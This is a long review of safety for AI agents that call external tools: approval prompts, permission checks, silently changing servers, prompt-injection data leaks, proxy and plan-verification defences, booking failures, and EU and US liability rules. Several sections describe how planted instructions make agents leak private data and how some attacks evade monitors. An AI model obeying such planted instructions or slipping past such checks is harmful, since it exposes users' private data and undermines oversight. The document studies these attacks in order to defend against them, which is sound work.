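Majeed and colleagues counted an application toward the 37.2% if its code contained an approval step, whether or not the step was on, so the share that asks by default may be lower. Yao and colleagues found an approval rule on by default in a similar share, 8 of 25 applications (32%). But nearly a third of Majeed and colleagues' applications are developer tools or components that pass calls along, and for these the prompt may belong in another program.

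Developers prefer controls that users set in advance, but these don't help someone who sometimes wants to delete a database and so has to leave the tool enabled.

Even a host designed to relay questions depends on the code in its development kit. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript kits with the protocol's specification and confirmed 13 places where the Python kit failed to enforce a requirement and 19 where the TypeScript kit did. One function checks whether a host supports elicitation, but not whether it supports the kind the server is requesting. A server could therefore ask a host that can only show forms to open a web page, and the user might never see the request.

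Both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, and a second suite also reported no failures of required items. Sun and colleagues explain that these suites mostly send correct messages and check the replies, so they can miss a kit that accepts incorrect messages. The researchers tested the kits against the November 2025 specification. Most of the 32 gaps concern details such as malformed web addresses and have little to do with approval. Still, anyone who adds an approval signal to the protocol should also write tests in which a host sends it incorrectly.

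Approval can't replace a missing permission either. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) ran 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks under different controls. The ordinary controls in the table include approval prompts, ownership checks and content scanning.

| Controls | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Ordinary controls, with every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
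| Ordinary controls, with every prompt declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| A check of explicit permissions on every call | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

Declining every prompt still let three attacks through, because some routes to protected information never triggered one, and it also stopped 11 legitimate tasks. With explicit permissions, the runtime checks the caller, the tool and the resource that the call would affect. Some actions then also need the user's approval, but that approval can't authorise an action that wasn't already permitted.

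The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liu wrote both the test cases and the two systems that passed them. On tasks from an independent benchmark with live models, the two systems blocked all ten calls aimed at an attacker's goal, but they also refused 40 other calls. In 13 sessions, the unguarded agent completed the user's task and the guarded one didn't. The permissions in this test came from the benchmark's solutions to the tasks, which a real host wouldn't have. Somebody would have to write the permissions before the agent started work and guess what it would need.

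### Do people read the prompts?

Yao and colleagues counted whether a person has to decide, not whether the person pays attention. The evidence on attention is discouraging.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although most of those commands are probably safe.

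A classifier, a model that judges each call automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default, in place of the prompts, for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A tool author who left out a confirmation step because Claude asks before destructive calls may no longer be able to rely on those prompts.

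Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. In a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people supervising more familiar activities did better. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. One of the seven was permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 12 of 34 people approved.

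The value of a prompt depends heavily on which of the two results applies. Suppose an agent attempts one unwanted destructive call in each of 100 typical pairs of applications and tools. By default, about 35 of the calls would reach a person. If every application prompted unless a tool was labelled safe, about 94 would. That change would raise the number of calls people stop from about 5 to 13 if they catch 13.6% of bad calls, and from about 21 to 56 if they catch 59.6%. At the lower rate, more than 80 of the 100 calls would still go through even with the extra prompts. These figures are only illustrative, since neither study used these tools.

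One response is to ask less often. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models reviewers whose attention runs down, a host that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively. That is plausible, but it comes from a model and not from an experiment with people. Yan tested one way of asking less by having some participants write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and the average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9. But they approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they were asked about, 66.8% compared with 40.3% among people who saw every prompt. Perhaps having set a rule made people feel that they had already been careful. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule writers separately instead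 of assigning them at random.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of these, calls ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script could do anything. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that permission systems should make it clearer whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, as an "always allow" button does, since a person who keeps clicking "approve" may just be tired.

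People also seem to become less strict as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share of code changes they approved rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, and they wrote 22% fewer comments. The agents may have improved in that time, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

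Turning prompts off is worse. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on tasks with planted attacks. With automatic approval on, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, but the agents also completed more of the legitimate work, which is presumably why people turn it on. Blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced successful attacks, and the agents completed slightly more work. The trials ran automatically, so they don't show how many of the attacks a tired user would have approved anyway.

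### What this means for dividing the duties

These results favour placing a safety duty on hosts, since the host's default determines most outcomes and the host's maker can change it without waiting for thousands of tool authors. But a duty to show a prompt would be too weak, because a host could meet it by prompting for every call, and users would soon approve everything. A better rule would require hosts to limit what a call can reach and to prompt only for the few permitted actions that are hard to undo. The makers of seven development kits could start by turning on the approval options they already offer.

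Tool authors have less reason to add a question than it seemed, because most hosts can't relay it and many people won't read it. They have more reason to make mistakes reversible, since a delay before permanent deletion, for example, also protects a user who clicked "approve" without looking. The five tiers measure only confirmation, so Yao and colleagues can't say how many tool authors already make mistakes reversible.

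The 39 hosts that behave the same with or without a destructive label are a problem for any proposal to base duties on what tools declare. More labels won't help until integrators write code that acts on them. A host can also satisfy the safety manual for the customer-record tool and still flood an employee with prompts, as in the example of the 5,000 erasure requests. The tool's author could limit prompts per hour, and could also accept an automatic check in place of a person if somebody has measured how many bad calls the check catches.

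An outside examiner could usefully vet hosts, which none of the existing directories does. There are far fewer popular hosts than tools, and one test of a host's default covers every server a user connects to it. Among tools, the examiner could begin with those labelled read-only or non-destructive, because these are the ones a carefully designed host would run without a prompt.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens in real use, and the maker of a popular host could settle much of it. It could randomly assign new users to one of three groups: a prompt before every call, a prompt unless the tool is labelled safe, or an automatic check with prompts only for permanent actions. With users' consent, it could occasionally show them a dangerous request that would do nothing if approved, as in Anthropic's test, but in their own projects. It should then publish how many of these requests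 each group stopped, how much real data people lost, how many legitimate tasks failed and how many users turned the protection off. If people still caught only one dangerous request in seven when prompts were rare and clearly worded, it would make little sense to base anyone's safety duties on asking users for approval.

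## Can checks keep up when tools are chosen and combined at run time?

A carmaker picks its parts, checks the assumptions behind them and freezes the design before it sells the first car. It can also choose and test any later software update before releasing it. An agent's integrator often can't do the same. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent booking a flight and a nearby hotel for a conference in Berlin. The agent searches the web, reads a blog post about a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a Python library that the post recommends. Whoever configured the agent may never have heard of the library.

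A host can take the crude approach of refusing any tool that isn't on an approved list. The user loses the discount, but it's hard to think of a better check for code that the agent found a minute ago. Approved tools are a harder problem because a remote tool can change after its approval, and the model decides which tools to combine and in what order. In assume-guarantee terms, the integrator has to show that a tool's surroundings never break the tool's assumptions, even though those surroundings keep changing.

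### Tools that change after approval

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry that had published more than one version by August 2026. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers while the meaning or destination changed. The silent changes include every rewritten description, so many may be harmless rewording. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote service to a different internet address under the same registry name. Most were probably routine migrations, but hosts that had already installed the server got no notice, and the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover.

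The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so these figures miss most changes in what the tools do. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly by sending test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers, eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' answers changed, although the researchers had pinned every server to one version. Three of the changes appeared after a reinstallation of the same version. Changes in other software that the server relies on may have caused these, in which case even the tool's author may not know that the tool behaves differently.

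Chen and colleagues propose that the host record a tool's outputs on a set of test inputs when it approves the tool. Before using the tool later, the host sends it a secret random sample of those inputs and refuses the tool if the new outputs differ too much from the recorded ones. In a trial with an agent whose tools had changed, this check reduced the number of tasks that used corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. Two of ten altered tools always passed because none of the recorded inputs triggered their new behaviour.

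A simple version of the check shows why rare changes are hard to catch. If a changed tool answers a share q of inputs differently, then m independent random tests all miss the change with probability

(1 − q)^m

With 64 tests, the host has about a 4% chance of missing a change that affects 5% of inputs, but about a 53% chance of missing one that affects 1%. An attacker would choose to affect only rare inputs. The check also can't detect a tool that answers correctly while copying the user's messages to a stranger. It suits a search tool better than a deletion tool, because every test of a deletion tool would use up a dummy record.

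Changed definitions are easier to notice. A host may reuse a server's tool list for a limited time, five minutes in the Model Context Protocol documentation's example, and then has to fetch it again. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, hosts have to opt in to be notified of changes under the July 2026 specification. But a host can fetch a new list without anyone reviewing it, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that current hosts don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

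Requiring tool authors to announce changes in behaviour would add little work for most of them, since they usually know about the changes first. Integrators would in turn have to withhold a changed tool until somebody has repeated the tests. OpenAI's directory already does this when a tool's definition changes, but not when its code changes.

### Safe tools that leak data together

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls a dangerous combination of three capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An instruction planted in the untrusted content can make the model read the private data and send it out. The three capabilities may come from separate tools, such as one that searches the user's files, one that reads web pages and one that sends emails. Each tool could pass vetting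 on its own, like Ravindran and Deochake's database and GitHub tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore call the risk a property of the session, not of any single server.

An integrator can't analyse every combination of tools beforehand, although a carmaker might be able to for a handful of motor layouts. An agent with 20 tools can make 20³ = 8,000 different sequences of three calls and 3.2 million sequences of five, not counting differences in the arguments.

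The host can watch the session and, once the agent has read untrusted content, could require approval for any call that might send data out. The current annotations only partly support this rule. The open-world label can indicate that a tool deals with outsiders, but none of the four labels marks private data. The rule also does not address leaks that involve no attacker, where the model sends the wrong thing to the wrong people.

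### ChainCaps: authority that can only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example of such a leak. A user asks an agent for an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. It has permission for each call, but together the calls send salary data outside the company.

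ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that sits between the host and its servers and sees every call. It gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations the data may still reach. When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the proxy calculates

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where B is a budget and Pass(t) is the most that the tool's manifest allows for its outputs. If the salaries may only appear on the user's screen, and the industry figures may go to the screen or out by email, the summary may only go to the screen. The proxy shows it to the user and blocks the email. However many tools the agent adds to the chain, an intersection can't contain a destination that one of the ingredients lacked.

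A language model mixes everything it has read, and the proxy can't trace which words influenced which output. ChainCaps therefore also keeps a budget for the model's whole context, which shrinks with everything the model reads. After the model has opened the salary file, it can't email anybody in that session, even about something unrelated. Resetting this budget between tasks reduced wrongly blocked work from 45% to 20% in a set of difficult legitimate cases. For exceptions, the proxy accepts a signed, single-use permission for one particular transfer.

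The researchers tested ChainCaps with five models, on 56 tasks with an attack and 26 without, running each task three times.

| Result | Without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, by model | 25.2% to 67.8% | 0% to 4.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, by model | 100% | 96% to 100% |

The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. Most of the remaining successful attacks used routes that it can't fully monitor, such as writing a script and running it later. Jiang and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke this type of failure, so the first row doesn't show how often ordinary agents leak data. They also adapted 46 attacks from other researchers' benchmarks, and ChainCaps blocked all of them in replays.

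On recorded runs, ChainCaps blocked about three times as many attacks as a simplified version of Fides, an earlier system that labels data by how secret it is. A single label is awkward when some data may go to one folder but not to email, and other data may go to email but not to that folder. With ten independent destinations, a labelling system would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labels to cover every combination, while a budget needs ten yes-or-no entries.

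All this depends on how well the manifests are written. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts and 90.9% with checklist-guided ones. With naive manifests it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the legitimate tasks also failed. The percentages look like 10 and 3 out of 11, so the test was probably small, but the gap is too large to ignore. It is consistent with Karunanithi's finding that ChainCaps enforces wrong manifests as strictly as right ones.

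Neither a tool's author nor the organisation that runs the agent can write a good manifest alone. The author knows where the tool can send data and what its output contains, but only the organisation knows that the salary file must stay inside the company. ChainCaps keeps these facts in separate fields, so each party could fill in its own, although Jiang and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

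### Checking a plan before the first call

Budgets control where data goes, but some rules concern the order of calls. An airline's agent may have to check that a passenger hasn't flown yet before it cancels the reservation. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the model write its plan in a small formal language before it calls any tool. A verifier then tries to prove that every path through the plan satisfies each tool's contract, obeys the policy and can't get stuck. If a plan cancels the reservation without the check, the verifier rejects it and the model tries again. A monitor also examines each call during the task, since the model may depart from its plan.

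A plan makes it possible to enforce steps that must follow a call, such as reading a file back after the agent writes it. A monitor that checks only the next call can block a bad write but can't ensure that the file is read back afterward.

Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents never broke a specified rule, while the best of the other systems followed the rules in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark. Soteria's agents also completed more tasks. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. On a harder set of file and document tasks, no model finished more than 19% under Soteria.

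The perfect record covers only the rules the researchers wrote down, and they corrected some and added others while auditing the results. Writing the rules and contracts took them a few hours for each benchmark. That is little work for an airline with a fixed set of tools, but an agent that finds a library in a blog post has no contract to check it against. He and colleagues also assume that the contracts describe the tools correctly. If a result contradicts a contract, the monitor stops the task, but by then the tool may already have cancelled the wrong reservation.

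### A €1,600 trip on a €1,500 budget

Some failures remain even when the agent follows every rule and every tool provides accurate information. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, for a total of €1,600. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has spent €900 and has no trip.

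A host could avoid this by asking for both prices first, adding them up and stopping before it spends anything. The tools would have to offer quotes, or holds that expire unless the agent confirms them. Booking the hotel first would also help, if the host knew that the hotel was refundable, that the flight wasn't, and what the flight would cost. No annotation includes this information, and both booking tools could truthfully have the same four labels.

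Trofimov and Novikov group such failures into three families. Uncertainty failures arise when the host gets no confirmation of whether a call worked. Workflow failures arise when an action takes effect before the whole task has succeeded or failed. Interaction failures involve a party outside the task, such as another agent or a supplier.

| Family | Failure | Example | What would help prevent it |
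|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The agent retries a payment and pays twice | A payment number that lets the server recognise a repeat |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The agent assumes a payment worked and completes an unpaid order | A way to look up the payment's status |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund for a payment that never happened | A refund function that first checks for the payment |
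| Workflow | Residue | The non-refundable flight survives the abandoned trip | Cancellation terms that the host can read, or a hold |
| Workflow | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before a manager rejects the candidate | A draft or delayed release |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that the agent reserved under a plan it later dropped | A lasting identifier for the reservation, so the host can track what depends on it |
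| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | A queue or other control at the file itself |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over when outsiders can see the offer |

The uncertainty family contains three failures because a host that gets no reply can cause such a failure in only three ways: by repeating the call, carrying on as if it had worked, or trying to reverse it. The catalogue leaves out planning mistakes, such as booking the wrong city, and tools that their authors describe falsely.

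### Four limits on what a host can do alone

Trofimov and Novikov identify four points where better code in the host can't provide a general guarantee. They haven't yet published formal proofs, but the arguments are short.

When a payment call gets no reply, the host can retry and risk paying twice, continue and risk leaving the order unpaid, or request a refund and risk getting back money it never spent. If it gives up, the payment may have gone through without the order being completed. Waiting avoids all four outcomes but leaves the task unfinished. The host can finish the task safely only if the server reports whether the payment went through or recognises a repeated request.

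Combining two irreversible bookings with different companies is also risky. If the host crashes after the first, or the second company stops responding, the user may be left with only one booking and no way to undo it. Preventing this would require both tools to support a preparatory step, in which each guarantees that it can complete its booking before the host proceeds with either one.

Two agents may also make irreversible changes to the same thing, where the order matters. The host can't undo one and reapply it later, so something has to set their order before they take effect. Similarly, if a supplier has bought materials because of an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the purchase. The host can only keep the supplier from seeing the offer too soon, if the tool allows that.

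The protocol offers limited help. The idempotent label marks a call as safe to repeat, but doesn't provide a number that a server could use to recognise a repeated payment. An author can add such a number to the tool's input format, but each host then has to discover it separately. Experimental "tasks", added to the protocol in November 2025, give the host a handle for checking a call's progress. But the handle can itself get lost in transit, and cancelling a task doesn't undo its effects.

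Some duties therefore can't move to the host. A host can refuse any payment tool that lacks a status lookup, and for large payments it probably should, but only the tool's author or the company behind the service can supply the lookup. Trofimov and Novikov compared six agent runtimes and proposals. None covers all eight failures, and those that cover several rely on their own developers to describe each tool's behaviour by hand.

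### Certificates for machines that meet in a field

Farm machines can be combined for the first time in use. A baler behind a tractor can control the tractor's speed and steering, and the two may come from different companies. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) explain in *Digital Dependability Identities* that products then on the market worked only in fixed pairs, which the manufacturers had analysed together in advance. There were too many possible pairs to analyse them all.

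They propose conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. A machine's certificate lists several guarantees, each with conditions. Some conditions are demands on other machines, and others are facts that a sensor or a person can confirm during use. Experts check the safety argument before the product ships, while the machines check the conditions themselves. For the baler, the strictest guarantee allows full automation anywhere. A weaker one allows it only in certain areas, such as fields away from houses, and a default one always holds but allows very little.

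Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to the method, describes two checks. When the machines connect, software compares each demand with the guarantees on offer. A demand and its matching guarantee must concern the same type of service, and any numbers in them must be compatible. During operation, each machine keeps checking whether its conditions hold and sends the others its current guarantees. In the book's example, a robot arm may move faster if a laser scanner can guarantee more time before a person could reach it. At an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, an extra 80 centimetres of monitored floor gives the robot another half second to stop.

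The customer-record tool could have a certificate of this kind, though this is an extrapolation from machines to software. Its author could turn the four assumptions in the safety manual into two conditions:

permanent deletion = approval AND token AND log AND recent backup

hiding for 30 days = token AND log

At connection, the host provides everything the first condition requires, including a backup every night at 3 a.m., which is within the tool's 24-hour limit. A host with weekly backups would fail this check and could only hide records. The table shows the accepted host over two days, with the token and log working throughout.

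| Time | Employee available | Age of last backup | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Yes | 6 hours | Delete or hide |
| Monday, 7 p.m. | No | 16 hours | Hide |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m., after the nightly backup failed | Yes | 30 hours | Hide |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m., after a new backup at 10:30 | Yes | 30 minutes | Delete or hide |

A single test at connection would have missed Tuesday morning's problem.

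The method needs a shared vocabulary, which Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies to write. If one host's maker uses "approval" to mean a person's decision and another uses it to mean an automatic classifier's, the software will match both. Somebody must also pay experts to check each certificate. Schneider and colleagues describe ConSerts as an early version that isn't yet mature, and support them with worked examples instead of accident figures.

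### What remains unproved when a model plans the calls

The baler's maker knows that the machine will bale hay, so it can list the hazards, such as the tractor moving off by itself while somebody stands in front of it, and design the certificate around them. A general-purpose agent has no such list. The certificate for the customer-record tool shows whether the conditions for a deletion hold, but not whether the shop wants that customer deleted.

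Schneider and colleagues also warn that a combination of safe components isn't automatically safe, so their certificates can include conditions about the combination. An engineer can work out these conditions for a tractor, but if an agent combines 20 tools at run time, somebody would have to think of conditions such as "the salaries must not reach the mailing list" beforehand.

One response is to write a contract for the agent as well as for its tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to the agent's sequence of calls. In its refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. After an excessive refund, investigators could ask whether the service supplied the wrong limit or the agent ignored the right one. Midway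 through a task, however, the monitor may only be able to report that nothing has failed yet and that an obligation is still unmet.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that guarantees for such agents can only be probabilistic. Writing mainly with robots in mind, they want separate checks on whether the plan fits the user's intentions and the rules, whether the surroundings are ones for which somebody has certified the agent, and whether it carries out the plan safely. If these hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then all three hold with probability at least

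p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

even if the failures are related. Three checks at 99% each give at least 97%.

The formula is sound, but the 99% is hard to establish. Bensalem and colleagues list as open problems how to estimate the probabilities from runs that aren't independent, and how to keep them valid when conditions change. A supplier can measure a relay's response time and expect the same figure next month, but a model that followed planted instructions in 1% of last month's tests may do much worse once an attacker finds a better wording, and its provider may have replaced it by then. A host can still enforce hard limits around the model, as ChainCaps does for data visible to it, but the host can't prove that the plan within those limits is good.

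### Who should own a hazard that no tool creates?

In their farm example, Schneider and colleagues assume manufacturers have agreed that the maker of an automated application is responsible for the whole combination of machines while the application runs, including machines that other companies built. The baling program runs on the baler and commands the tractor, so the baler's maker is responsible. By analogy, whoever supplies the host would be responsible for an agent, because the host commands the tools.

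This is a reasonable starting point, since a tool's author can't see the rest of the session. (An author who puts a file reader, a web browser and an email sender on one server can see the danger of combining them, and should be responsible for it.) But the maker of a general-purpose host knows less than the baler's maker does. It can't know that this trip has a limit of €1,500 or that this spreadsheet is confidential, and the user may have added half the servers last week.

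The duty is easier to meet if each part falls to whoever has the knowledge it requires. A host's maker can recognise some dangerous combinations without knowing the task, such as private data in a session that has read a stranger's web page, or a payment that got no reply. It should build in protection against these. Budgets and confidentiality rules should come from whoever sets the agent its task, often a company that configures the host for its staff. If that is a private user, the host has to ask for these limits in plain language and be cautious where it gets no answer. The tool's author should supply what nobody else can, including honest descriptions, notice of changes, quotes and a way to find out whether a call worked.

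The main objection is that this lets each party blame another. After the salary leak, the host's maker could point to a missing confidentiality rule, and the company could reply that any well-designed host would have asked before emailing a spreadsheet. Making the host's maker responsible for everything would be simpler, but it would push general-purpose hosts towards refusing most combinations, because the four limits would still apply to them.

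An experiment could measure what would be lost under the simpler rule. Researchers could run a few hundred ordinary office tasks on a random sample of servers, repeating every task under three arrangements. The first would be a host with cautious defaults and no help from authors, the second would add manifests, quotes and status lookups from the authors, and the third would also add rules from the organisation. During the runs, the researchers would change some tools without notice, plant instructions in web pages and cut off the replies to some payments. They would then count leaks, duplicate payments, stranded bookings, unfinished tasks and the hours each party spent on preparation. If the host alone did nearly as well as the other arrangements, there would be little reason to require more of authors than honest descriptions. If it stayed safe only by refusing most of the work, the case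 for duties on authors would be very strong.

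## Who pays for harm, and does liability make both sides careful?

If every party to a loss can blame another, the injured person may get nothing. Liability law deals with this by separating what the injured person can claim from what the companies owe each other. Suppose an AI agent on a home computer deletes the only copy of a family's photographs, and a recovery firm charges €6,000 to restore them. If the family can claim the whole sum from the host's maker, they don't have to work out whether the host or the tool was at fault. The host's maker can then try to recover some or all of it from the tool's author.

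The author and the integrator can agree in advance, by contract, how to share such a bill. That contract generally can't remove the family's claim, because the family never agreed to it.

### Which losses the new EU rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. It covers products that reach the EU market after that date. A host released earlier stays under the 1985 rules until a substantial modification makes it legally a new product.

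Software is a product under Article 4, however people get it (Recital 13). The rules therefore cover a chat service that runs entirely on its provider's computers, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally leaves out. A tool's author is also a manufacturer if the tool is supplied commercially, even for free.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, so it doesn't cover many of the losses that agents cause.

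| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes | The family didn't use the data for work |
| The same, but the family has a backup | Probably nothing to claim | Restoring the data costs nothing |
| An agent turns off the heating in a private house, and a frozen pipe floods it | Yes | Damage to private property counts |
| An agent drops a shop's customer database | No | The shop uses the data professionally |
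| An agent pays €900 for a flight that the user can't use | No | The only loss is money |
| An agent emails a salary list to outsiders | No | Leaks are a matter for data-protection law |

A freelancer who keeps family and client files on one laptop can claim under the Directive if a defective product ruins the laptop, because it is partly for private use. But if an agent deletes the files, the freelancer can't claim for any that had even some professional use. The Directive leaves other claims in place, such as those for breach of contract or negligence, and a business that loses its database has to rely on these.

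A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, including how tools and hosts affect each other. A warning can't make up for missing safety, so an author can't escape liability just by publishing a long safety manual. The manufacturer still owes full damages if an attacker exploits a defect, for example through prompt injection.

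The injured person's own negligence can reduce their claim. But foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, and a host's maker would struggle to argue that careless approval was unforeseeable after Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

The family has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court will presume the product defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the family has shown to be likely. A host maker that keeps no log may therefore struggle to defend itself.

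### When both companies owe the whole sum

If a defective component makes a product defective, Article 8 makes the manufacturers of both liable, provided that the product's manufacturer integrated the component or consented to its integration. Under Article 12 they are jointly and severally liable, so the family can claim all €6,000 from either. Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting that liability, so a cap in a host's terms of service wouldn't reduce the family's claim.

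The component's maker has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. If the photo tool sends a confirmation request and the host returns "accept" without showing it to anyone, the defect is in the host's design, and the tool's author should not be liable. The author would also have a defence if the host's maker had told it to leave out the confirmation request.

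The drop-database tool's author would have a weaker defence, even if the database were private, because the tool could have refused. A court might well decide that going ahead was a defect in the tool itself.

Whoever compensates the family can seek recourse, which means recovering money from the others who are liable. Under Article 14, national law determines each party's share. An exception in Article 12(2) allows a small software firm, roughly one with fewer than 50 employees, to agree with an integrator that the integrator won't seek recourse against it. The family can still sue the small firm directly.

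Free and open-source software is outside the Directive if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a company then builds the software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects under recital 15. The table assumes that the tool was defective and the host itself was not.

| Who wrote the tool, and how it reached the host | Whom the family can claim from | Who bears the €6,000 in the end |
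|---|---|---|
| A large company; bundled with the host | Either company | Probably the author, through recourse |
| A small firm with a waiver; bundled | Either company | The host's maker, if the family claims from it |
| A hobbyist, non-commercially and as open source; bundled | The host's maker | The host's maker |
| A company; added by the user without the host maker's consent | The author | The author |
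| A hobbyist, non-commercially and as open source; added by the user in the same way | Nobody, under the Directive | The family |

National laws should differ little on the family's side, because Article 3 forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than the Directive unless it allows it. In Germany, a government bill would replace the Product Liability Act of 1989. The bill had its first reading in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, on 4 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and was due to take effect on 9 December. The law firm CMS describes the draft as essentially a one-to-one transposition of the Directive.

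BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical-technology association, confirms this for components. Section 4 of the bill makes the component's maker and the product's maker both liable if the product's maker agreed to the integration, and exempts non-commercial open-source software. Countries may still differ on recourse, which determines how much an author finally pays.

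### A remote tool that the user added

Suppose the photo tool runs on its author's server, and the family connected it by pasting its address into the host. The tool is probably a component, since the definition in Article 4 includes intangible items "inter-connected with" a product. The definition also includes related services, which are digital services without which the product can't perform one of its functions.

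That alone doesn't make the host's maker liable for the tool. The connection must also be within the maker's control, which requires the maker to have made, authorised or consented to it. Under recital 18, a maker doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. A box where users can paste any address seems only to make a connection technically possible.

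Recital 50 gives a contrasting example in which a television is presented as including a video application, but the buyer has to download it from another company's website. The television's maker is liable for defects in the application, alongside the company that made it.

The connectors and plugins in a host maker's own directory fall between the two. If the maker advertises that its assistant can organise photographs, and the user only has to switch on a listed connector to make this work, the case resembles the television. A bare list of compatible servers is closer to recommending brands. No court has decided this under the Directive, which doesn't yet apply to any product.

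Even if the tool is outside the host maker's control, the family can claim from the tool's author if the tool is itself a product. The author may argue that it supplies a service, since the Directive doesn't apply to services as such. That argument would be unconvincing for software that sorts photographs, because recital 13 includes software that people use over a network, but more convincing for a tool that books a human courier.

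The family could also argue that the host was defective. People often connect unfamiliar servers to hosts, and a host that lets any server delete files without asking may not offer the safety the public expects. This claim concerns the host's own design, so it doesn't depend on consent to the tool.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence for defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control, so an author who makes a remote tool dangerous by updating it is still liable.

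### The component-parts rule in the United States

US courts generally protect the makers of sound components from liability. The standard statement of this rule is section 5 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that isn't binding but that state courts can adopt. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). California's courts follow it too, according to the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*.

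Under section 5, a component's seller is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, the component itself is defective and causes the harm. In the second, the seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

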